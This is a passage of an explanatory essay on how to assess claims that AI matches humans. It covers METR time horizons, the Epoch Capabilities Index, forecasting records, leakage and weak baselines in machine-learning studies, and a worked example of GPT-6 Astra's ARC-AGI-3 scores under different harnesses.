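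Witkin's *Against the METR graph* raises a more basic objection, that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed too few people, chosen from too narrow a group. A computer can score all the tasks, none requires working with others, and mistakes have severe consequences in only a few. METR acknowledges that the tasks differ from real work in these ways. Its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares an 8-hour horizon to what a new hire or outside contractor could do in that time. An experienced employee who knows the project could often do the same work much faster.

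METR's 2025 comparison found that horizons were also growing exponentially in several areas besides software, but their lengths varied widely. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen and clicking were up to about 100 times shorter than those for software. Tesla's driver-assistance system improved much more slowly than the language models. The time it drove before a person took over doubled about every 20 months.

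### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is roughly

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how sharply scores rise with capability. Epoch estimates all these numbers together from the known scores. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through models that took both tests, much as Elo ratings compare chess players who have never met.

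GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, or 166 in another of Epoch AI's analyses. The increase was uneven. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

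Epoch AI also tested statistically for a change in speed and found that growth in the index became 90 per cent faster in April 2024, and growth in METR's horizons became 40 per cent faster that October. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the horizon at 80 per cent success. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, close to METR's own estimate. But both measures rely heavily on computer-based tasks with easily checked answers, so their agreement is weak evidence about other kinds of work.

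The ECI scale is arbitrary, so a model that scores 150 isn't necessarily 50 per cent more capable than one that scores 100. A single score also hides differences between subjects. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee gives Astra 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 for software engineering, although its overall score was lower than Astra's.

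Progress inside the companies may have sped up again. METR investigated Anthropic in 2026 and estimated that the company's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives the plausible range as about 1.3 to 3 times in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thought that AI's help with research probably explained most of the acceleration. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs could explain much of it. Outsiders will struggle to settle this, because Anthropic had METR redact some of the most important evidence.

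### Results on real work

Naam mainly argues that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do at work. OpenAI and Google have published data on how often their staff's AI agents complete tasks of different lengths. By his calculation, the agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on the ECI and METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times longer.

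Part of this gap was expected, because METR timed programmers who were new to the task and had estimated that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. That leaves a factor of three or four unexplained. Staff also don't choose tasks for AI at random. If they hand over harder work as the models improve, the success rate at a given task length can stay flat while the models get better. The figures overstate the AI's ability if staff mostly hand over tasks they expect it to complete. Naam's data are good evidence that current agents often fail at fairly short real tasks, but weaker evidence about how fast they are improving.

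A small test at Epoch supports the same conclusion. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that six models attempted tasks from Epoch's own work and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Two of the six had the highest ECI scores of any model.

### What the experts forecast

Forecasts avoid the problem of choosing examples in hindsight, since forecasters name the task before anyone knows the result. The best-known surveys come from the research group AI Impacts. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks.

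Some of the median forecasts were far too late. The researchers expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for North American students, in about 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a score of 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper. The best student had scored 90. The comparison is imperfect because the problems were already public and the model used a lot of computing power, but the forecast was still about 25 years too late. The researchers also expected AI to write a good high-school essay by 2026, which ChatGPT could arguably do in 2022.

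The median forecast was that by about 2022 a robot would fold clothes as well and as fast as a typical shop assistant, but no robot could do so by then. The robots that companies showed folding clothes in 2024 were still much slower than people.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier contests. The typical expert expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the typical superforecaster in 2035. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025. Across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the experts 24.6 per cent.

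Other forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, predicted that by late 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take people months. Naam says this overestimates the length of real tasks AI can do by more than 100 times. His comparison is a bit harsh, because *AI 2027* defined its task lengths in METR's terms and expected some gap with real work, but that doesn't easily explain a gap so large.

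In these examples, people underestimated AI on tests with clear answers and overestimated it on physical or messy work, but a handful of cases can't establish a rule. The survey answers also depend heavily on the question. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 2,778 researchers gave AI an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but an even chance of being able to fully automate every occupation only by 2116. The two questions are so similar that the 69-year difference makes it hard to put much trust in either date.

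### From one system per task to one model for many

The systems in the four historical cases were all narrow. When most AI was narrow, capabilities spread to new tasks only as fast as teams could build new systems.

Improving a general-purpose model can improve its performance on hundreds of tasks at once, including many its developers never tested. To build one, developers first train a large network to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of books, websites and computer code. This teaches it something about nearly every subject people write about. They then train it to follow instructions and solve problems, often with reinforcement learning, and give it tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code.

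A milestone list understates the breadth of recent progress, because a single entry such as "GPT-4, 2023" can cover as many tasks as a hundred earlier systems. But most of those tasks can be done by reading and writing.

### Can general-purpose models do the older tasks?

Chess is the easiest to test. In August 2025 Kaggle, Google's data-science platform, held a tournament for general-purpose models. OpenAI's o3 won, beating xAI's Grok 4 by four games to none in the final. Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated player in history, commentated and guessed that o3 played at a rating of about 1200. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 1200 would score about one point in 16,000 games against a player rated 2882, Carlsen's peak. Newer models are probably better, but no general-purpose model is known to play as well as a dedicated chess program without running one.

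The kind of network used in general-purpose models can learn to play chess well. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), DeepMind researchers trained one on 10 million games scored by the chess engine Stockfish. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, but it could only play chess. A general-purpose model that can run code could instead download Stockfish and play its moves. Whether that counts as playing chess depends on the test's conditions.

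General-purpose language models have also contributed to chip design, but on a different task from AlphaChip, which places macros. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a computer program, scores each new version automatically and builds on the best ones. Google's engineers used it to improve the code describing an arithmetic circuit for an upcoming TPU. AlphaEvolve found unnecessary bits to remove, and the engineers checked that the circuit still worked. The contribution was small, and Google's other design software had found the same saving independently.

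More demanding tests of AI agents are now appearing. The benchmark in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) has 206 tasks from specialist partners across 11 fields, including chip design. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came top overall despite being poor at software engineering, so the overall ranking is a bad guide to which model would do best in chip design. Each field also has only 19 tasks on average, so the score of a model that got half of them right would have a margin of error of more than 20 percentage points.

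Fusion control and air combat require fast decisions. TCV's policy had 50 microseconds to choose each set of voltages. A large language model typically needs milliseconds to produce a single word, so it couldn't control the plasma directly, but it could write the code or the reward function for a smaller network that does. In *Eureka* (2023), researchers at Nvidia and several universities had GPT-4 write reward functions for 29 simulated robot tasks. The resulting policies outperformed ones trained with rewards written by human experts on 83 per cent of the tasks. The TCV team needed some trial and error to design its reward, so such help could be valuable, although nobody is known to have tested it on a tokamak.

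### Physical work

General-purpose models have recently become much better at controlling robots. On RoboDojo, a benchmark in which a model controls a simulated two-arm robot, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent, compared with 27.6 per cent for Fable 5.1, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8 per cent. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 also beat most systems built specifically to control robots, and that it can do some robot tasks it wasn't explicitly trained for. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes Anthropic's description of the model controlling real robots to solve a puzzle cube and unscrew a bottle cap.

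The score more than doubled between two versions, which is remarkable, but the model still failed about a third of the benchmark, which was run in a simulator. Anthropic chose which robot demonstrations to show. Even people who are very impressed by these models tend to treat physical work separately. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick calls the model "almost" an artificial general intelligence, but the definition he uses covers only intellectual tasks on a computer. He calls it "jagged" because it still falls well behind people in parts of many of those tasks.

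One of those weaknesses may be learning on the job. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models struggled to learn from experience when Epoch had them play a complex board game repeatedly. New employees usually improve a lot in their first few weeks, so a model that can't do the same is at a disadvantage in most jobs, even if it starts well.

Robots are already doing some factory work. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 per cent success rate. That would be an excellent score on most benchmarks, but on a production line someone has to notice and correct the roughly 40 failures in every 1,000 attempts.

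## What the cases share, where they differ, and how to judge such a claim

The table below puts the seven questions from the opening section to the four cases on the usual list.

| Question | Chess, 1997 | Air combat, 2020 | Plasma control, 2022 | Chip layout, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task and omissions | Win a match at tournament speed; nothing in the game left out | Win one-on-one gun fights; no missiles, wingmen or faulty sensors | Hold current, position and shape; no fusion power or internal instabilities | Place macros; timing and power left out of the reward |
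| Simulator or hardware | Neither needed, because a computer can represent chess exactly | Simulator | Trained in a simulator, tested on a real tokamak | Software, with some layouts used in real chips |
| Information and actions | Both sides saw the whole board, but only IBM could study its opponent's recent games | Agent received exact data on both aircraft; pilot had a headset display | Magnetic sensors in, 19 coil voltages out; no human equivalent | Program scored thousands of layouts quickly; engineers waited up to 72 hours for results |
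| Baseline | World champion | One F-16 pilot | The team's own accuracy targets | Google's engineers, RePlAce and a weak form of annealing |
| Trials | 6 games | 5 fights | A handful of experiments, few repeated | 5 blocks, chosen by Google |
| Outside reproduction | Other programs beat champions later | None of Falco itself | Similar methods worked on two other tokamaks | None published; usually lost to rivals on public circuits |
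| Use | Stronger programs now run on phones | Related agents in flight tests | No known everyday use | Several generations of Google's chips |

Each case has a different weak point. The chess match was too short, the pilot had worse information than the agent, the fusion team didn't test its policy against a conventional controller, and outsiders can't check Google's results on its own chips.

### What the successes have in common

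The two features that helped AlphaZero are present to some degree in all four cases. A computer could score each attempt, and it could make many attempts quickly. Deep Blue didn't learn by practising, but its fast search also let it check a huge number of options.

Third, experts in each case did a great deal of work before the computer could start. They wrote Deep Blue's chess patterns, built Falco's league of opponents and designed the rewards for the plasma and chip programs. People have to redo much of this work for each new task.

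The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests based on François Chollet's ARC puzzles, proposes similar conditions for today's reasoning models. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) argues that these models can automate a field if they have learned enough about it and their answers can be checked exactly. General knowledge then replaces some of the experts' preparation. But collecting that knowledge and building the checks is expensive, so the foundation expects automation to reach profitable fields first.

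### A task without cheap practice

Four successes can share a feature by coincidence, so it helps to look at a task without that feature. Political scientists try to predict where civil wars will break out. They can check a prediction against what happened, but they can't rerun history a million times, and no simulator can produce realistic new wars. If practicing many times matters, machine learning should have little advantage here.

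Several prominent studies seemed to show the opposite, reporting that complex machine-learning models predicted civil wars much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) re-examined this work in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* and found errors in all four papers that compared the two approaches. Once these errors were corrected, the complex models did not do substantively better.

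The errors were forms of *data leakage*, in which a model gets information during training that it shouldn't have when researchers test it. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* compares this to teaching to the test, or even giving away the answers before an exam. In three of the civil war papers, researchers had filled in missing data using the training and test data together, or had reused a dataset filled in that way. The fourth paper gave the model inputs that were stand-ins for the outcome.

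Leakage can happen in three main ways:

- The researchers don't keep the test data fully separate from the training data.
- The model uses information it shouldn't have. For example, a program might "predict" high blood pressure from a list of the patient's tablets.
- The test cases differ from the ones the claim is about.

The last of these is also the problem with using simulator results to support claims about real aircraft.

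Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. In one review of legal research, 156 of 171 papers had problems. The list includes only reviews that found errors, so it can't show how common leakage is across science.

Civil war prediction fits the explanation, but school essays fit it less well. No formula can reliably grade an essay, yet ChatGPT could arguably write a good one in 2022. It had learned much of what essay writing requires by predicting text, a different task that a computer can score. The shared features therefore explain the four narrow systems better than they predict what general-purpose models will be able to do.

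### Three kinds of achievement

Deep Blue and Falco beat a person. How impressive that is depends on who the person was and whether the terms were fair.

The TCV policy showed a new way to build a controller. Its main promised benefit was less work for engineers, so the best test would be to time two teams, one using each method, as they prepare the same new plasma shape. The result would still be useful even if a conventional controller were slightly more accurate.

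Google claimed that its chip layout program improved on what engineers and existing software could do. That claim would be wrong if a program that needs less computing power made better layouts. This is why people have argued much more about the choice of baseline for chips than for fusion.

### Weak baselines and missing failures

The best count of weak baselines comes from research on fluids. Engineers use partial differential equations to describe how quantities such as the pressure and speed of air around a wing vary across space and time. Solving these equations on a computer can be slow, so many researchers have tried to speed it up with neural networks.

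McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, found 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard method at this. They judged that 60 of them, or 79 per cent, had used a weak baseline. They applied two rules:

- Compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time.
- Compare the new method with an efficient existing one.

The first rule matters because standard methods can also run faster if the user accepts a less accurate answer. Without it, a researcher could run a program at low accuracy, compare it with the same program at high accuracy, and report a large speedup.

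McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines. The standard method beat the neural network in seven of them. In one case, a claimed 1,000-fold speed-up shrank to sevenfold, and in another, a claimed speed-up became a tenfold slowdown. McGreivy and Hakim mostly chose highly cited papers on fairly simple problems, so these ten may not be typical. Still, solving fluid equations has all the features that the four successes share. A computer can measure the error, and existing programs can generate as many training examples as researchers' computing budgets allow. These features make a task suitable for machine learning, but they don't guarantee an improvement on good existing software.

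Published papers also rarely report failures. In a random sample of papers, McGreivy and Hakim found 232 whose abstracts mentioned positive or negative results. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both, and none mentioned only negative ones.

McGreivy and Hakim also looked at 60 papers on a type of neural network known to be slower than standard methods at solving these equations. Only five of the abstracts compared its efficiency with that of standard methods. Among the 76 papers that claimed to outperform standard methods, 61 made that comparison in the abstract. McGreivy and Hakim call this evidence, but not proof, that researchers leave out bad results, since there could be other reasons for the difference.

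Suppose 20 teams test a method that is no better than the old one, and each has a 5 per cent chance of getting a good result by luck. On average, one team will succeed. If only that team publishes, readers will see one success and no failures. So it matters how many trials there were and who chose them.

### Choosing the people to compare with

Comparisons between AI and people can also be flawed. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) summarises a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues, who found that researchers often tested small groups of people who were easy to recruit, gave people and models different questions, and didn't report the uncertainty in their results.

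*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' knowledge of chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people and systems the same instructions and tools, and testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.

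A representative sample is right for testing claims about people in general, but other claims require a different choice of people. Testing Falco against an average adult, for example, would be useless. Deep Blue's team didn't need a sample because they wanted to beat one particular person.

A fair comparison also has to separate performance from competence, a distinction that *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) takes from earlier work by Firestone. A person or an AI system can have the ability a test measures and still do badly because of how the test is run. Banger, for example, might have fought better in a real cockpit.

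### The opposite mistake

It is also a mistake to dismiss a result because the method seems unintelligent or the first version is limited. People in 1997 could fairly say that Deep Blue had won a short match by calculation, but those who concluded that the best human players would stay ahead were wrong within a decade. People who wrote off Go programs in 1997, or driverless vehicles after DARPA's 2004 desert race, were also wrong.

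Air combat is a partial example, because AI agents soon moved from the simulator to a real jet, but nobody has yet published evidence that they win real dogfights. In chip layout, the evidence so far favours the sceptics.

Academic research can make AI look worse than it is by testing old models. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined thousands of studies of language models. In the median study, the model was 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about nine months of progress at the recent pace of about 14 points a year. Most papers didn't give the date of the test, though, and in those that did, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or about three months. Roughly half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the model tested. *Frontier Lag* did not rerun any of the studies, so it doesn't show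 how many conclusions would change with a newer model.

Even people who design tests to expose AI's weaknesses can underestimate it. Before releasing its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation expected AI to keep needing more actions than people to solve an unfamiliar game. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation reports that by September AI no longer needed more.

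### A worked example: GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small puzzle games. On each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and chooses an action, such as moving in a direction or clicking on a square. Nobody explains the rules or the aim, so the player has to work them out by experimenting. The score for each completed level is roughly

(actions a person needed / actions the AI needed)²

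If a person needed 10 actions, a model that needs 20 scores 25 per cent and one that needs 100 scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. When the benchmark came out, the best model scored 0.5 per cent.

In September 2026 ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. The main difference was the *harness*, the software that connects a model to a task. A language model has no memory of earlier requests unless software supplies it. On ARC-AGI-3, the harness sends the model the grid, passes the model's action to the game and controls what information from earlier turns the model receives. According to *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), a harness can also provide tools and organise the model's planning.

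ARC Prize uses two harnesses:

- The *Standard harness* gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model can carry forward notes that it chooses to keep.
- The *Provider Adapter harness* uses memory features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, it keeps the model's hidden reasoning from earlier turns and condenses the history when it gets too long.

It is a bit like the difference between a detective who has only her notes and one who also remembers what she was thinking when she wrote them.

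ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that affects how much the model works through a problem before it answers:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Each headline figure is the best of six scores. This hardly matters for the Provider Adapter, where every score is above 96 per cent, but it matters a lot for the Standard harness, where the scores range from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent.

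The Standard score is better for comparing models, because they all take the test under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter score is a better guide to what a customer could get from Astra on these games using OpenAI's own features. OpenAI had already argued for such features in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). At the time, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and cut off the oldest part of a long history. Fixing both problems raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent on the public games.

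ARC Prize had originally ruled out special harnesses for its official scores, with good reason. One that researchers built using three of the public games raised another model's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on one game but left it at 0 on another. The concern that a harness may help only on certain games is weaker for Astra's, because OpenAI says the harness's settings do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3, and they worked on games the company hadn't seen.

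OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says the model "saturates" the benchmark, and lists its 99.9 per cent next to 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scores come from different harnesses, although a footnote mentions Astra's. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison is Astra's 62.7 per cent with Sol's 7.8, which is still an enormous improvement. It also reports that OpenAI used the 99.9 per cent score to declare the start of an era of artificial general intelligence (AGI).

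ARC Prize agreed that Astra was a major advance. Using the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. But ARC Prize wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

ARC Prize's claim that people can solve 100 per cent of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among people who completed that level, so it leaves out those who got stuck. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public games. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on a harder set, so it may have done better than the average tester even with the Standard harness.

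People saw the grid as a picture, while OpenAI's tests gave the model a text version. The testers had no notepad, but they could remember their own reasoning from one move to the next, so the Provider Adapter makes the comparison fairer in that respect. The costs still differed: the 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished.

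The ARC-AGI-3 trials are better than those in most of the historical cases, because ARC Prize chose the games, kept them private and ran both tests itself. Keeping the games private reduces the risk of leakage, which probably affected the earlier ARC puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 used those puzzles' colour code in its reasoning during a test, although nobody had given it the code. Some risk remains, since the new games have to pass through a company's servers during testing. Outsiders can inspect the testing software but can't rerun the tests on the private games.

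Astra is a commercial product, but hardly anyone needs software that wins these games. Astra's score on them is weak evidence of how well it does other work, and even a newer version fell short in Epoch's small test on real tasks.
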